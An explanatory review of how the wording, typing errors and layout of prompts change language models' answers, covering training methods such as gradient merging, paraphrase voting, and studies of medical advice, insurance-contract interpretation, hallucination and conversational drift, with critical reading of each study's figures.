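If poor grouping by meaning causes unstable answers, training a model to group prompts better should make its answers more stable. Sadrieh tested this with a contrastive method called CoIN, which pulls together the hidden states for different wordings of one question and pushes apart those for different questions. CoIN usually acts on the hidden state at the end of the answer, and in that form it improved the grouping there but much less at the end of the prompt, where the model begins its answer.

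Sadrieh therefore moved the training target to the end of the prompt in two models with 0.6 and 1 billion parameters. This raised their scores from 0.08 and 0.21 to 0.61 on a measure of how much closer prompts asking the same question are to each other than to prompts asking different questions. Performance didn't improve in either model, and variation between wordings stayed the same or grew slightly. Better grouping wasn't enough to make answers more stable in these models, but it may still matter in larger models or alongside other changes.

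### Training on many wordings

Another explanation is that models learn each question in too few wordings. One remedy is multi-template training, which presents the same question in several templates with the same correct answer. Sadrieh trained four models this way on 48 datasets and tested them on 11 new ones. Shuffling all the templates together raised the average score by 2.4 to 6.3 points out of 100 compared with training on one template. The scores measure how much the model's written answer overlaps with the correct one. Part of the gain could come from extra training, since the multi-template models took several times as many training steps.

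Exposing models to more wordings improved average performance in these experiments, but it didn't reliably make individual answers more consistent. Local variance, which measures how much a single question's score changes between wordings, fell in some models but not in others.

A consistency loss targets stability directly by penalising disagreement during training. For two wordings of one question, let $p_a$ and $p_b$ be the probabilities the model gives to possible tokens, averaged over the answer. The training then minimises:

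$$\text{error on the correct answers}+\lambda\cdot\operatorname{JS}(p_a,p_b)$$

JS, the Jensen–Shannon divergence, is zero when the two sets of probabilities match and increases as they move further apart. $\lambda$ sets the weight of the penalty. With more than two wordings, the method averages the penalty over every pair. The penalty is just as low when both wordings produce the same wrong answer, so only the first term pushes the model towards the right one.

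In Sadrieh's comparison, a consistency method called PPCL gave the lowest variation of any method on Llama-3.1-8B but the highest on both Qwen models. On the Llama models, it produced the closest agreement between outputs on the tasks and templates used in training, but not on new ones. A developer who tested only familiar templates could easily mistake that agreement for general robustness.

### When different wordings pull training in different directions

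Training adjusts a model's parameters, the numbers that determine its output. For each parameter, the gradient gives the direction and strength of the adjustment that would reduce the error. In multi-template training, each wording produces its own gradient, and the usual method averages them. In Llama-3.2-1B, Sadrieh found that the gradients from at least two wordings had opposite directions for 57% of the parameters. As a result, the averaged gradient was about a fifth smaller than the individual ones.

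If five wordings each pushed every parameter up or down at random, at least two would conflict on 94% of parameters. The actual figure of 57% is much lower, so the wordings mostly push the model's parameters in the same directions. The conflict was strongest in the first layers, where processing is probably still closest to the words themselves.

Sadrieh's method, Prompt-TIES, tries to prevent conflicting gradients from cancelling out. It works in three steps:

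1. For each wording, set the smallest 20% of the adjustments to zero.
2. For each parameter, choose the direction with the greater total strength.
3. Average only the adjustments that go in that direction.

Suppose five wordings lead to adjustments of +4, +3, +2, −1 and −3 to one parameter, and none is small enough to drop. The ordinary average is +1. The positive adjustments add up to +9 and the negative ones to −4. Because the positive total is larger in size, the method averages only +4, +3 and +2, which gives +3.

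The table compares the two ways of combining gradients for models in which Sadrieh trained every parameter. The variance covers only questions that the model can answer in at least one wording.

| Model | Gradients | Average score | Variance, written answers | Variance, option probabilities |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.2-1B | Averaged | 50.4 | 0.119 | 0.170 |
| Llama-3.2-1B | Merged | 50.0 | 0.067 | 0.151 |
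| Qwen3-0.6B | Averaged | 54.7 | 0.111 | 0.064 |
| Qwen3-0.6B | Merged | 54.1 | 0.056 | 0.063 |

Merging reduced the variance of written answers by 44% in Llama and 50% in Qwen, and lowered the average score by less than one point. When Sadrieh scored the same models by option probabilities, the reductions were only 11% and 2%. Merging may therefore have steadied how the models wrote their answers more than which options they preferred.

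Sadrieh argues that option probabilities hide sensitivity to wording, partly because capable models soon approach the maximum score. This ceiling can't explain the result for Llama-3.2-1B, which chose the right option only about half the time. The stronger argument is that people use written answers, so steadier writing is useful even if the model's underlying preferences have hardly changed.

Greater consistency didn't always mean greater accuracy. Sadrieh examined six questions on which an ordinary multi-template model varied the most. After merging, the model gave the same answer in every template for four of them, but one of those four answers was wrong. The gap between the best and worst templates across whole datasets also barely narrowed.

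The advantage disappeared in the two 8-billion-parameter models, which Sadrieh trained with LoRA, a technique that saves computation by training only a small set of added parameters. Sadrieh suspects that LoRA adjustments can't be merged parameter by parameter, but only the two larger models used LoRA, so the experiment can't separate its effect from that of size. Gradient conflict was at least as common in Llama-3.1-8B, at 63%, as in the 1-billion-parameter model, yet the larger model's answers varied much less, so the amount of conflict doesn't determine how sensitive a model is to wording.

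All this comes from one master's thesis, and the halving holds for only two very small models. The tests mostly required short answers, and the wordings came from templates rather than users' own messages with their typing errors. The thesis provides good evidence that gradient merging can make such models steadier, but it doesn't show that conflicting gradients cause the prompt sensitivity of today's leading models.

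### Voting over several wordings

Ordinary users, who can't retrain a model, can still reduce the effect of wording by asking a question in several wordings and taking the most common answer. They don't need access to the model's probabilities or hidden states, and they don't need to know why the wordings produce different answers. Step-by-step reasoning made Claude Opus 4.5 only slightly less sensitive to damaged wording.

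Suppose a yes-or-no question has a 70% chance of a correct answer in each wording, and the errors are independent. A majority vote over five wordings is then correct about 84% of the time:

$$\sum_{k=3}^{5}\binom{5}{k}0.7^k\,0.3^{5-k}\approx0.84$$

This method takes five model calls instead of one, plus another if a model writes the paraphrases. Stopping as soon as three answers agree would lower the average to 3.9 calls in this example.

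Voting helps only when the right answer is the most common one. If a question has a 30% chance of a correct answer in each wording, voting lowers that to 16%. On a test where half the questions are at 70% and half at 30%, voting makes the answers more consistent but leaves average accuracy at 50%.

Voting also fails when every wording leads to the same error. If someone types 59 minutes instead of 95 in the train question, every faithful paraphrase will contain the mistake, and five matching answers of 15:49 may make the wrong time more convincing. Voting can't correct a false fact that the model has learned and repeats in any wording.

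Sadrieh's review describes a more elaborate version called Ask Me Anything, which turns each input into several question-answering prompts. It combines their noisy answers using weak supervision, a way of learning from imperfect sources without correct labels. This could beat a single carefully written prompt. Self-consistency looks similar, but it samples several chains of reasoning from one fixed prompt, so it reduces sampling randomness without correcting errors caused by that prompt's wording.

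### Why a better prompt doesn't make a stable model

Developers often search for the wording that scores highest on a set of trial questions. COPLE, one of the methods Sadrieh reviews, repeatedly replaces words in a prompt according to their influence on trial tasks. Such a search can raise performance considerably when some templates are consistently bad. It is especially useful for a company whose software always sends the same template.

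The search selects a wording but doesn't make the model less sensitive to wording. In Grid B, the invented example with two good wordings and two bad ones, it would raise accuracy from an average of 50% to 75%. The model's answers to the four wordings would not change, so neither would the local variance. In Grid A, where every wording scores 50% but on different questions, the search would not raise accuracy.

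The winning score is also likely to be too high. Suppose a developer tries 20 templates that all have a true accuracy of 70%, each on its own random sample of 200 questions. The best one would score about 76% on average, just by chance. On new questions it would score around 70%, so developers need to test the chosen prompt on questions they didn't use in the search.

A prompt that works for one model may not work for another. When Sadrieh looked for the best single training template for each dataset, the same template was best for both small models on only about 30% of the datasets. Changing the model can therefore mean repeating the search, as can changing the task.

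A prompt search can aim for stability as well as a high score. BATprompt alters the input and has a language model revise the prompt until it withstands the changes. This could help with users' spelling mistakes, which vary the input even when the surrounding template is fixed. But it protects only the revised prompt, so the model's sensitivity returns when someone uses a different one.

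## Wording effects on medical and legal questions

Most of the experiments so far used test questions, where a wrong answer only lowers a score. In medicine and law, people may act on a model's advice, so an answer that changes with the wording could harm them. How much an experiment shows about that risk depends on whether the rewording kept the facts of the case, whether the researchers repeated identical prompts to measure sampling randomness, and whether they recorded a test score or a decision.

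### Medical exam questions

*When Large Language Models Fail in Healthcare* (Alkaeed, 2026) tested five older models on MedMCQA, a set of over 194,000 multiple-choice questions from medical education. Two of the models, GPT-3.5 and Llama 3, are general-purpose, and the other three specialise in medical or biological text. The study drew 100 questions at random for each of three conditions: original wording, medical terms replaced with synonyms (such as "pyrexia" for "fever"), and restructured sentences.

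The table gives the percentage of replies that were valid, and the percentage of valid replies that followed the prompt's instructions. Each cell lists the figures for the original, synonym and restructured prompts, in that order.

| Model | Valid replies (%) | Followed instructions (%) |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 99.2, 96.1, 94.2 | 98.9, 95.1, 93.3 |
| Llama 3 | 99.4, 96.2, 94.8 | 99.0, 96.4, 94.5 |
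| BioLlama3 | 99.1, 96.1, 93.3 | 99.3, 96.7, 95.3 |
| ClinicalBERT | 99.0, 96.3, 93.2 | 97.5, 95.0, 92.9 |
| BioBERT | 98.1, 95.7, 93.4 | 97.5, 94.9, 90.1 |

Synonyms lowered the rate of valid replies by about 3 points, and restructuring lowered it by about 5. Two measures of how closely the replies resembled the correct answers also fell by 2 to 8 points.

The paper's conclusion describes a drop in accuracy from 98–99% to 94–95%, but those figures match the rates of valid replies, and a valid reply can still be wrong. It is unclear what "valid" means, however, because Alkaeed counts a wrong diagnosis as a failure on this measure in one worked example. The patient in that example is a 72-year-old smoker with chronic obstructive pulmonary disease, and a model diagnosed fluid on the lungs after the sentences were rearranged. In the abstract, Alkaeed also warns of wrong dosages and invented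 medications, but the results don't include a count of either.

Some of the rewrites changed the meaning. For example, the paper gives "stethoscope" as a synonym for "auscultation", which is the examination a doctor does with a stethoscope. The restructuring procedure also swaps terms for related ones and makes rearranging the sentence optional. Alkaeed doesn't report running identical prompts more than once or say whether the three conditions used the same 100 questions. BioBERT and ClinicalBERT were designed to analyse text rather than write it, and the paper doesn't explain how they produced replies.

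The study is therefore weak evidence that rewording leads to dangerous advice. Kostić and colleagues also found only small losses on AMEGA's clinical cases. Alkaeed cites a 2024 test by Bolton and colleagues in which GPT-4 answered biomedical questions about as well after three character-level errors. Adding distracting sentences, which changes the content of a prompt as well as its style, lowered Mistral's score by 38%.

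### Advice on patients' messages

Gourabathina, Gerych and colleagues (2025), in *The Medium is the Message*, measured changes in medical advice instead of exam scores. They used 61 summaries of cancer patients, each with a question from the patient, and 147 health questions from Reddit. GPT-4 had written the cancer summaries. The researchers made nine edits to each case:

- Two edits swapped or removed references to gender.
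- Two changed the tone, making the patient sound unsure or adding "colourful" language such as "wow" and "really".
- Five changed the surface of the text, with typing errors, extra spaces, exclamation marks, all capitals or all lower case.

GPT-4, two Llama 3 models and Palmyra-Med, a medical model, replied to each version three times. The smaller Llama model then recorded whether each reply, including its own, said the patient should manage at home, see a clinician or receive a resource such as a lab test. The researchers compared the recommendations for edited messages with those for the originals, then subtracted the variation they found when they sent the original again. The table shows what the edits added, in percentage points, averaged over models and edits.

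| Advice | Any change | Change towards less care | Less care when clinicians advised more |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manage at home | 7.3 | 4.6 | 4.1 |
| See a clinician | 2.8 | 3.8 | 2.7 |
| Use a test or other resource | 3.2 | 1.0 | 1.6 |

Colourful language changed advice about managing at home most often, 12.9 percentage points more than repeating the original did. The increase was 7.0 points for typing errors and 6.0 for lower case. Changes towards self-management rose by 6.5 points with colourful language and 5.2 with lower case. The rise with typing errors was 1.0 point, too small to distinguish from chance.

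MIT News' *LLMs factor in unrelated information when recommending medical treatments* reports a 7 to 9 percent increase in suggestions to self-manage, but the paper gives that range for changes in either direction. If the first two columns of the paper's table are shares of all cases, as its definitions imply, the first minus the second is the extra changes towards more care. For managing at home, this is nearly 3 points, leaving a net shift of about 2 points towards self-management. That net shift is doubtful, because the paper's separate figures for the nine edits average 3.8 points towards self-management and 3.9 points away from it.

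The evidence of harm is clearer for clinic visits. The increase in changes towards less care was larger than the total increase in changes, so changes towards more care must have become about a point rarer than between repeats. On these figures, the edits lowered the share of patients advised to see a clinician by nearly 5 points. For tests and other resources, the net shift was about 1 point towards more care.

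Gourabathina and colleagues report that average accuracy didn't change, so a study that reported only accuracy would have missed the increase in wrong advice to seek less care. They caution that their results show general brittleness, and that a given edit won't reliably push advice in a given direction.

For most edits, the models changed their advice about seeing a clinician more often for women than for men, and more often wrongly told women not to go. Extra spaces led to about 7% more errors for women than for men. Advice about managing at home varied more for men, but women were still more often wrongly told to do so. Most of these edits added no information about the patient, unlike the biographies in Poole-Dayan and colleagues' experiment.

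The surface edits preserve meaning well, and their rates are much closer to real typing than those in *Brittlebench*, with typing errors affecting 3% of characters, for instance. (The published example of extra spaces also contains the word "male" in the middle of a woman's message, which may be a typesetting fault.) It is less clear whether the tonal edits preserve meaning. "I think I've developed a rash" expresses doubt about a symptom, and "really" or "very" can make a symptom sound more severe. Gourabathina and colleagues excluded conditions specific to one sex, but sex can still affect how likely a diagnosis is. A doctor might reasonably take any of these differences into account.

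A second experiment used 1,333 case descriptions, mostly from medical exams, and scored the models' diagnoses. Seven of the edits lowered accuracy by an average of 7.5 points when the models read the case directly and 7.6 points when they questioned a simulated patient over several turns. These figures don't support the paper's claim that conversation makes the problem worse. Judging by the sample count, the experiment collected one answer per case in each condition, so it didn't control for sampling randomness.

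Marzyeh Ghassemi, the senior researcher, says in MIT News that a follow-up study found no effect of the same edits on human clinicians' accuracy. That would support treating most of the edits as irrelevant to the correct advice. No patient acted on the models' replies, but the errors concern decisions that could delay treatment. All four models date from 2024 or earlier.

### When people write the messages themselves

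Language models wrote the tonal edits and software inserted the typing errors, so neither shows how patients phrase their questions. In *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public*, Bean, Payne and colleagues (2026) had 1,298 UK adults write their own messages. Participants received up to two of ten invented medical scenarios. For each, they chose one of five courses of action, from self-care to an ambulance, and named the conditions they considered relevant. The researchers randomly assigned them to use GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+, or to a control group that used their usual sources.

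When the models received the full scenario directly, they named at least one relevant condition in 94.9% of cases and chose the right action in 56.3%. People using the same models named a relevant condition in less than 34.5% of cases and chose the right action in less than 44.2%. The control group did no better or worse at choosing the action, but its odds of naming a relevant condition were 1.76 times those of the people using a model.

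In the transcripts, the models mentioned a relevant condition in about 69% of conversations, so about 26 points of the drop from 94.9% came before or during the model's replies. Another 34 points or more came after the model had named a relevant condition, because the participant left it out of the final answer. More than half of the loss therefore can't be due to the model's sensitivity to wording.

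Part of the earlier loss came from missing information, which rephrasing alone couldn't have supplied. In 16 of the 30 conversations that Bean and colleagues read closely, the user's first message left out necessary details. In seven of those 16, the user mentioned more symptoms later. CNA Lifestyle's *Health advice from AI chatbots is frequently wrong, study shows*, a reprint of a New York Times article, describes a participant who reported severe stomach pains but didn't say where they were or how often they occurred. The model suggested indigestion, but the scenario described gallstones.

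The evidence for an effect of wording comes mainly from one pair of messages. Two participants described the symptoms of a subarachnoid haemorrhage, a dangerous bleed around the brain, in very similar terms. One was advised to lie down in a dark room and the other to seek emergency care. Andrew Bean, the lead researcher, says in CNA Lifestyle that "very, very small words make very big differences."

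That may be true, but this pair of messages can't establish it. Nobody reports sending either message again, so the opposite replies could be due to random sampling. The differing words might also carry relevant information. If only one message said that the headache was sudden, for example, the two would differ clinically, because sudden onset is a warning sign of this kind of bleed. An experiment could separate these explanations by sending each message many times, then swapping the differing words one by one. The study randomised the source of help, not the wording, so its large sample makes the main comparison reliable but doesn't make the claim about phrasing any more precise.

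The researchers also had GPT-4o play the patient in place of the participants, in ten conversations for each combination of scenario and model. In 26 of the 30 combinations, the simulated patients either always or never chose the right action, and their results were a poor predictor of real people's results. Tests in which a model writes the patients' messages may therefore miss much of the variation in how people describe their symptoms.

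Participants made their choices between August and October 2024, and newer models have replaced the ones they used. According to CNA Lifestyle, an OpenAI spokesperson told the New York Times that the company had retired the model in the study and that, based on OpenAI's own data, its current models were about six times more likely to ask a follow-up question. More follow-up questions should help when information is missing, but a model that asks them may still give different advice for two wordings of a complete message.

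### Reading contracts

US judges often interpret a disputed term by asking what ordinary people would take it to mean. Federal judge Kevin Newsom has asked language models such questions in judicial opinions, including what "landscaping" means in a contractor's insurance policy. If the answer depends on the phrasing, a party could reword the question until it gets a favourable reading.

*Prompting from the bench* (Purushothama, Min and colleagues, 2025) tested 15 models on 138 invented insurance disputes. Each model was asked whether the policy covered the loss, with the question worded in nine forms. These included "is John covered by the insurance—yes or no?", the same question with "no or yes", and a version that asked whether John was *not* covered. Other forms asked the model to agree or disagree with a statement, or to choose a lettered option. The model reached the same judgement in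 all nine forms in only nine of the 2,070 combinations of model and dispute.

This result exaggerates the effect of style. A model that says "yes" to everything judges John covered when the question is positive and not covered when it is negative, so it counts as inconsistent even though its reply never changes. Several of the small models behaved much like this, and three gave the same judgement for all 138 disputes in the plain yes-or-no form. The difficult forms still had a large effect. Models went against their own majority judgement in 61% of cases when asked whether they disagreed that John was covered, but in only 13% when "yes or no" was reversed.

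All nine forms ask for the same judgement, but some are harder to read than others. Purushothama and colleagues acknowledge that disagreeing with a negative statement is hard for people too. They had human answers only to a plain question, so nobody knows how consistent people would be across the nine forms.

GPT-4 was more consistent than the overall figure suggests. It gave the same judgement in at least eight forms for 68 of the 138 disputes, and about 18% of its answers differed from its majority judgement. With the best possible cut-off, its probabilities in the plain form predicted the majority human view in 83% of disputes, while always answering "covered" would have been right in 61%. Some sensitivity remained in simpler questions, since only a third of the 2,070 combinations were unanimous even without the four most disruptive forms.

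The researchers read each judgement from the probability of the model's first token. This avoids sampling randomness but can overstate how much a written answer would change. Except for GPT-4, they chose models with little training beyond following instructions. The results may not apply to current models that reason before answering. The researchers also cite an experiment by Choi that used 2,000 ordinary paraphrases of each of five legal scenarios and found considerable sensitivity to wording across several models and ways of processing their answers.

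The wording of a rule can matter, as can the wording of a question about it. *Statutory Construction and Interpretation for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) edited five rules for AI systems so that different models would agree more often on how to apply them. Small edits cut disagreement to nearly zero, and most human annotators saw no substantial change in meaning. But one rule went from forbidding a model to "promote and condone" something to requiring it to "discourage and oppose" it, so part of the improvement may come from a change in what the rule says. The experiment measured whether models agreed with each other, not whether they applied the rules correctly.

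The best-controlled legal experiment on current models varies the layout of a request rather than its wording. In *Same Scores, Different Decisions*, Zhang, Chen and colleagues (2026) asked ten models whether a contract supported a statement, contradicted it or didn't mention it. The main comparison used one statement from each of 30 contracts and presented it in four layouts, keeping the contract, the statement and the correct answer the same. The model saw the statement alone, saw it among 17 but judged only that one, or judged all 17 with the chosen one either first or last.

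For four of the models, the researchers also compared 12 identical requests with 12 requests spread over the four layouts to see how much variation would have occurred without a change in layout.

| Model | Accuracy, identical (%) | Accuracy, varied (%) | Same answer 12 times, identical | Same answer 12 times, varied |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 5 | 82.5 | 85.3 | 29 of 30 | 23 of 30 |
| Gemini 3.5 Flash | 83.3 | 83.3 | 30 of 30 | 27 of 30 |
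| GPT-5.6 Terra | 81.7 | 77.8 | 24 of 30 | 22 of 30 |
| Jev 1.13.0 | 80.6 | 79.2 | 29 of 30 | 29 of 30 |

Terra changed its answer on eight statements when the layout varied and on six when the requests were identical, so the eight changes are weak evidence that it is sensitive to layout. Sonnet changed its answer on seven statements when the layout varied but on only one when the requests were identical, a difference too large to attribute to chance. Its accuracy was slightly higher with the varied layouts, though. Jev, which receives each statement as a structured choice instead of a written prompt, was equally consistent in both conditions.

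Consistent answers were not always correct. GPT-6 Astra, which took part only in the ten-model comparison, gave the same answer all 12 times on 28 of the 30 statements, but six of those 28 answers were wrong. On 93 further contracts, between 8% and 20% of the unanimous answers from each of the four models in the table were wrong. These scores measure agreement with an existing answer key, not the quality of advice to a client. But a lawyer who checked a contract by asking the same question in several layouts could get a dozen matching answers that are all wrong.

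## Why the effect matters more where models invent facts or drift

Rewording can change a model's advice about a contract or a rash, but it can also change its answers to school mathematics problems. The argument that it matters most in high-stakes tasks where models hallucinate or drift has four premises:

1. Rewording mostly changes answers that the model is unsure of.
2. Tasks that invite hallucination contain many such answers.
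3. A user normally sees one answer to one wording, and a false answer reads as fluently as a true one.
4. A wrong answer costs more when someone acts on it in a high-stakes field.

Alkaeed applies this reasoning to medicine and calls it unacceptable for a model's diagnosis to change with the wording of the prompt. A medical error does more harm than a wrong quiz answer, but that doesn't mean that models are also less stable on medical tasks.

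### Why unsure answers change more easily

Suppose a model answers a question twice, and each answer is independently correct with probability $p$. The chance that exactly one answer is correct is $2p(1-p)$, which is 9.5% when $p$ is 0.95 and 48% when $p$ is 0.6. This calculation also applies when the two prompts are identical, so it shows that uncertain answers are unstable without showing that wording causes the instability.

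To isolate the effect of wording, suppose a model chooses between two answers at temperature zero, so it always gives the more probable one. Suppose also that each rewording shifts the log-odds of the right answer by a normally distributed random amount with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. If the right answer starts with a probability of 60%, its log-odds are $\log(0.6/0.4)$, or 0.41, and about 34% of rewordings make the model answer wrongly. If it starts at 95%, its log-odds are 2.94, and only about one rewording in 600 does.

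Yu, Xie and colleagues (2026), in *Small Edits, Shifting Decisions*, found this pattern in French. They edited 3,360 questions by removing apostrophes, removing accents, or replacing letters with their neighbours on a French keyboard. The heavier edits changed about one word in 10 (one in 20 for apostrophes) and lowered six open models' accuracy by only 0.6 to 1.8 points. The researchers then sorted each model's originally correct answers by the gap in probability between the top two options. The quarter with the smallest gaps contained 63% to 97% of the answers that went from right to wrong, compared with the 25% expected if the gap made no difference.

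The heavier edits turned 115 of Qwen3-8B's right answers into wrong ones, and 99 of these were in the least certain quarter of its right answers. About 16% of the answers in that quarter became wrong, compared with less than 1% of the others.

*ProSA* (2024) also found that confidence correlated with robustness to changes in the prompt, on a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge. Both studies measured confidence by the probabilities of the answer options. Neither shows whether the link is as strong when a model writes a long chain of reasoning, where a near-tie could arise at any step.

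### Whether hallucination-prone tasks contain more unsure answers

*Same Question, Different Answers* (Faghih, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) tested 13 models on two sets of factual questions and two of mathematics problems. The factual sets were SimpleQA, which asks for short facts that models often get wrong, and TruthfulQA, which targets common misconceptions. GPT-4.1-mini reworded the questions, and automatic checks removed rewordings that seemed to change the meaning. The models answered without random sampling. In the table, a right answer counts as lost if the most common verdict across the wordings is no longer "correct".

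| Benchmark | GPT-4.1: right originally | GPT-4.1: right answers lost | GPT-4o: right originally | GPT-4o: right answers lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 38.3% | 11.3% | 19.8% | 31.9% |
| TruthfulQA | 76.3% | 5.8% | 56.6% | 11.2% |
| MATH-500 | 94.4% | 4.4% | 79.2% | 6.1% |
| GSM8K | 94.0% | 1.9% | 94.0% | 2.0% |

Both models lost the largest share of their correct answers on the test where they scored lowest. Some of those answers were replaced by "I don't know", which is less dangerous than an invented fact. The MATH-500 figure for GPT-4.1 corresponds to only about six questions.

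By a stricter measure, though, wording seems to matter more for mathematics than for factual questions. GPT-4.1 answered 70% of the GSM8K problems correctly in every wording, 24 points below its score on the originals. On SimpleQA the gap was 13 points. But people disagreed with the automatic check on 7.6% of the GSM8K rewordings they reviewed, compared with 3.1% for SimpleQA. If the people were right and the faults fell at random, nearly half the GSM8K problems would have had at least one faulty rewording, since each had about eight. When Faghih and colleagues also required GPT-5 to approve each rewording, the share of problems on which GPT-4.1's usual result differed from its result on the original fell from 3.1% to 2.0%. The mathematics results therefore probably overstate the effect of wording.

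A more serious objection is that models are often confident when they are wrong, so a falsehood that a model has learned thoroughly may survive rewording as well as a fact does. In the French study, Gemma-3-27B got 21.3% of the questions wrong. On 16.6% of the questions, it gave a wrong answer with a probability of at least 80%, so nearly four in five of its errors were confident. The heavier edits raised the 16.6% only to 16.9%. Qwen3-32B had similar accuracy, but only about one in seven of its errors was that confident.

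Some models also avoid hallucinating by declining to answer. Llama-3.1-8B declined 96% of the original SimpleQA questions, and its verdict varied across rewordings for only 4% of them. GPT-4.1 usually tried to answer, and its verdict varied for 30%. The instability therefore depends on both the task and how readily the model guesses.

### Instructions that change how often models guess

Accuracy can hide an effect on hallucination, because a false answer and "I don't know" both count as not correct. On SimpleQA, rewording lowered GPT-3.5's share of right answers only from 9.1% to 7.1%, but its share of wrong answers fell by almost 9 percentage points, and the share of questions it declined to answer rose by 11. Ten of the 13 models declined more often after rewording.

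Faghih and colleagues found a larger effect when they told models to write several paraphrases of a question before answering it, which they hoped would help the models retrieve what they knew. The table shows the results for four of the seven models they tested.

| Model | Right, before and after | Wrong, before and after | Declined, before and after |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 9.2%, 12.3% | 39.5%, 68.2% | 51.3%, 19.4% |
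| GPT-4.1 | 39.4%, 41.8% | 50.0%, 50.2% | 10.6%, 8.0% |
| GPT-4o | 20.9%, 18.4% | 25.5%, 18.9% | 53.6%, 62.7% |
| Qwen3-8B | 2.7%, 4.0% | 48.3%, 76.3% | 49.0%, 19.7% |

The researchers describe this as an improvement for six of the seven models because more answers were right. But GPT-3.5 gave about nine extra wrong answers for each extra right one, and Qwen3-8B gave more than 20. Anyone who relied on those answers would have been better off without the instruction. GPT-4o became more cautious, so the same instruction can raise hallucination in one model and lower it in another.

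Asking for brevity could plausibly raise hallucination too, since it leaves less room for caveats. In the tone experiments, GPT-4o did well with the rude phrase that told it to leave out extra text, but the questions were multiple-choice, so the results don't show whether a short free-text answer would contain more invented facts.

### Predicting which wordings will fail

Wording would be less of a problem if software could warn users about a risky prompt before they relied on the answer. *Benchmarking Prompt Sensitivity in Large Language Models* (Razavi, Soltangheis and colleagues, 2025) introduces PromptSET, a dataset for testing whether such prompts can be identified in advance. It contains 11,469 factual questions, each with nine rewordings. Two small models, LLaMA 3.1 8B and Mistral-nemo, answered every version, and the paper compares several methods for predicting which answers would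 be right.

Some of the questions came from TriviaQA, and others from HotpotQA, where an answer requires facts from more than one document. On TriviaQA, the best method, a classifier trained on the wording of the prompts, was correct about 66% of the time. Predicting failure for every prompt would have been correct a little over half the time.

The published results imply that the models answered only about 11% of the HotpotQA prompts correctly. Always predicting failure would therefore have been right about 89% of the time, compared with 71% for the most accurate prediction method. No method had an F1 score above 0.38 on HotpotQA, where a perfect score is 1. F1 combines the share of correct answers that a method identifies with the share of its predictions of success that prove right.

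Asking the models to predict whether they would succeed did not help. LLaMA predicted success for nearly every HotpotQA prompt. Those predictions included 94% of the prompts that went on to succeed, but only 12% of them were correct.

Even the 66% may have little to do with detecting fragile wordings, because a method can score well by recognising hard questions, which tend to fail in every version. A fairer test would use questions that the model answered correctly in some wordings and incorrectly in others, and check whether the method can tell which wordings led to the wrong answers. Some of the rewordings also changed what the question asked. One replaced "At which city do the Blue and White Niles meet?" with a version that asked for a "geographical location", and the model gave "Sudan's confluence", a reasonable answer to the new question, instead of Khartoum.

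A developer who can see a model's probabilities has more information, but careless typing can make those probabilities misleading. Yu and colleagues found that when Qwen3-14B gave its answers a probability of about 46%, 51% were right on the original questions but only 34% on the heavily edited ones.

### Disagreement between wordings as a warning

If a question has one correct answer and a model gives incompatible answers to two rewordings that keep its meaning, at least one answer must be wrong. A user can notice this without knowing the correct answer.

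The results from Faghih and colleagues give a rough idea of how useful this warning is. They graded each answer as right, wrong or declined, and recorded whether the grade was the same in every wording. A right answer whose grade changes would be a false alarm for the user. For the other questions, the figures are minimums, because several different wrong answers all get the same grade although a user would see them disagree. These are the results for GPT-4.1:

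| Benchmark | Questions right originally: grade changes | Other questions: grade changes |
|---|---|---|
| SimpleQA | 33.9% | 42.1% |
| TruthfulQA | 22.7% | 54.2% |
| GSM8K | 25.9% | 36.2% |
| MATH-500 | 8.1% | 37.5% |

On TruthfulQA, a user who distrusted every GPT-4.1 answer that changed with the prompt would have doubted 23% of the model's right answers. The user would also have been warned about at least 54% of the questions it originally got wrong or declined. About 43% of the questions whose grade changed had started with a wrong or missing answer, compared with 16% of those whose grade stayed the same. Disagreement between answers is a good reason to check a source, but it doesn't show which answer to reject.

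Agreement across rewordings can be weak evidence that an answer is correct. GPT-4.1-mini got 80% of the SimpleQA questions wrong, and its usual grade across rewordings matched its original grade on 93% of the questions, so most of its wrong answers stayed wrong. The grades don't show whether it repeated one false answer or invented several. Agreement would mislead a user only if the model repeated the same false answer, as all four models did in some of the unanimous but wrong contract answers.

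Suppose a model answers 80% of questions correctly, and 90% of those right answers stay the same however the question is worded. Half of its wrong answers are fixed misconceptions that also stay the same. Out of every 100 questions, 82 then get a consistent answer, which is right for 72 and wrong for 10. A consistent answer therefore has about an 88% chance of being right, compared with 80% for the model's answers overall.

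### Drift within a conversation

When a model drifts, an early mistake can spread to later answers. If a model wrongly says that the 14:50 train arrives at 16:35 and the user then asks about a connecting bus, the wrong time is already part of the prompt. The model may well use it, even if the second question is clear. The wording of the first question could therefore affect the answer to the second.

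*LLMs Get Lost In Multi-Turn Conversation* used more than 200,000 simulated conversations to compare how models perform when they get complete instructions and when they get the same instructions piece by piece over several messages. Average performance across six tasks was 39% lower when the instructions came in pieces. Most of the drop came from less reliable results, and relatively little from a decline in the models' best achievable performance. The models often guessed at missing details early on and then relied too heavily on those guesses.

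The main cause in that experiment was the timing of the information. When the researchers put the same pieces into a single message, the models did nearly as well as with the original instructions, although the wording had changed. The experiment shows that models can fail to recover from a bad start, but not that casual phrasing causes one. In the medical experiment with edited case descriptions, the edits did about as much harm in a single message as over a conversation.

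Alkaeed uses "instruction drift" for a different kind of failure, a formatting error in one reply rather than a gradual departure. In a worked example, a model kept the right diagnosis after the researcher replaced terms in the prompt, but it renamed the required "answer" field.

People also use "drift" for changes in a model's behaviour caused by its developer's updates. A prompt that worked in spring may fail in autumn, even in a new conversation. Such an update may be why the same 50-question politeness test gave different results when Dobariya and Kumar repeated it on GPT-4o in 2026. An evaluator can check for these changes by saving a set of prompts and running each one several times at intervals. To check for drift within a conversation, the evaluator can instead put the same question to the same version of the model early and late in the conversation.

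### How small risks add up

Many high-stakes tasks take several steps, such as reading a file, extracting the facts, applying a rule and writing a recommendation. Suppose each step has a 2% chance of an error caused by wording, and the steps are independent. The chance of at least one such error in ten steps is:

$$1-(1-0.02)^{10}\approx0.18$$

Real steps are unlikely to be independent. Let $h_t$ be the chance of an error at step $t$ when all the earlier steps were free of one. The general formula for $T$ steps is:

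$$1-\prod_{t=1}^{T}(1-h_t)$$

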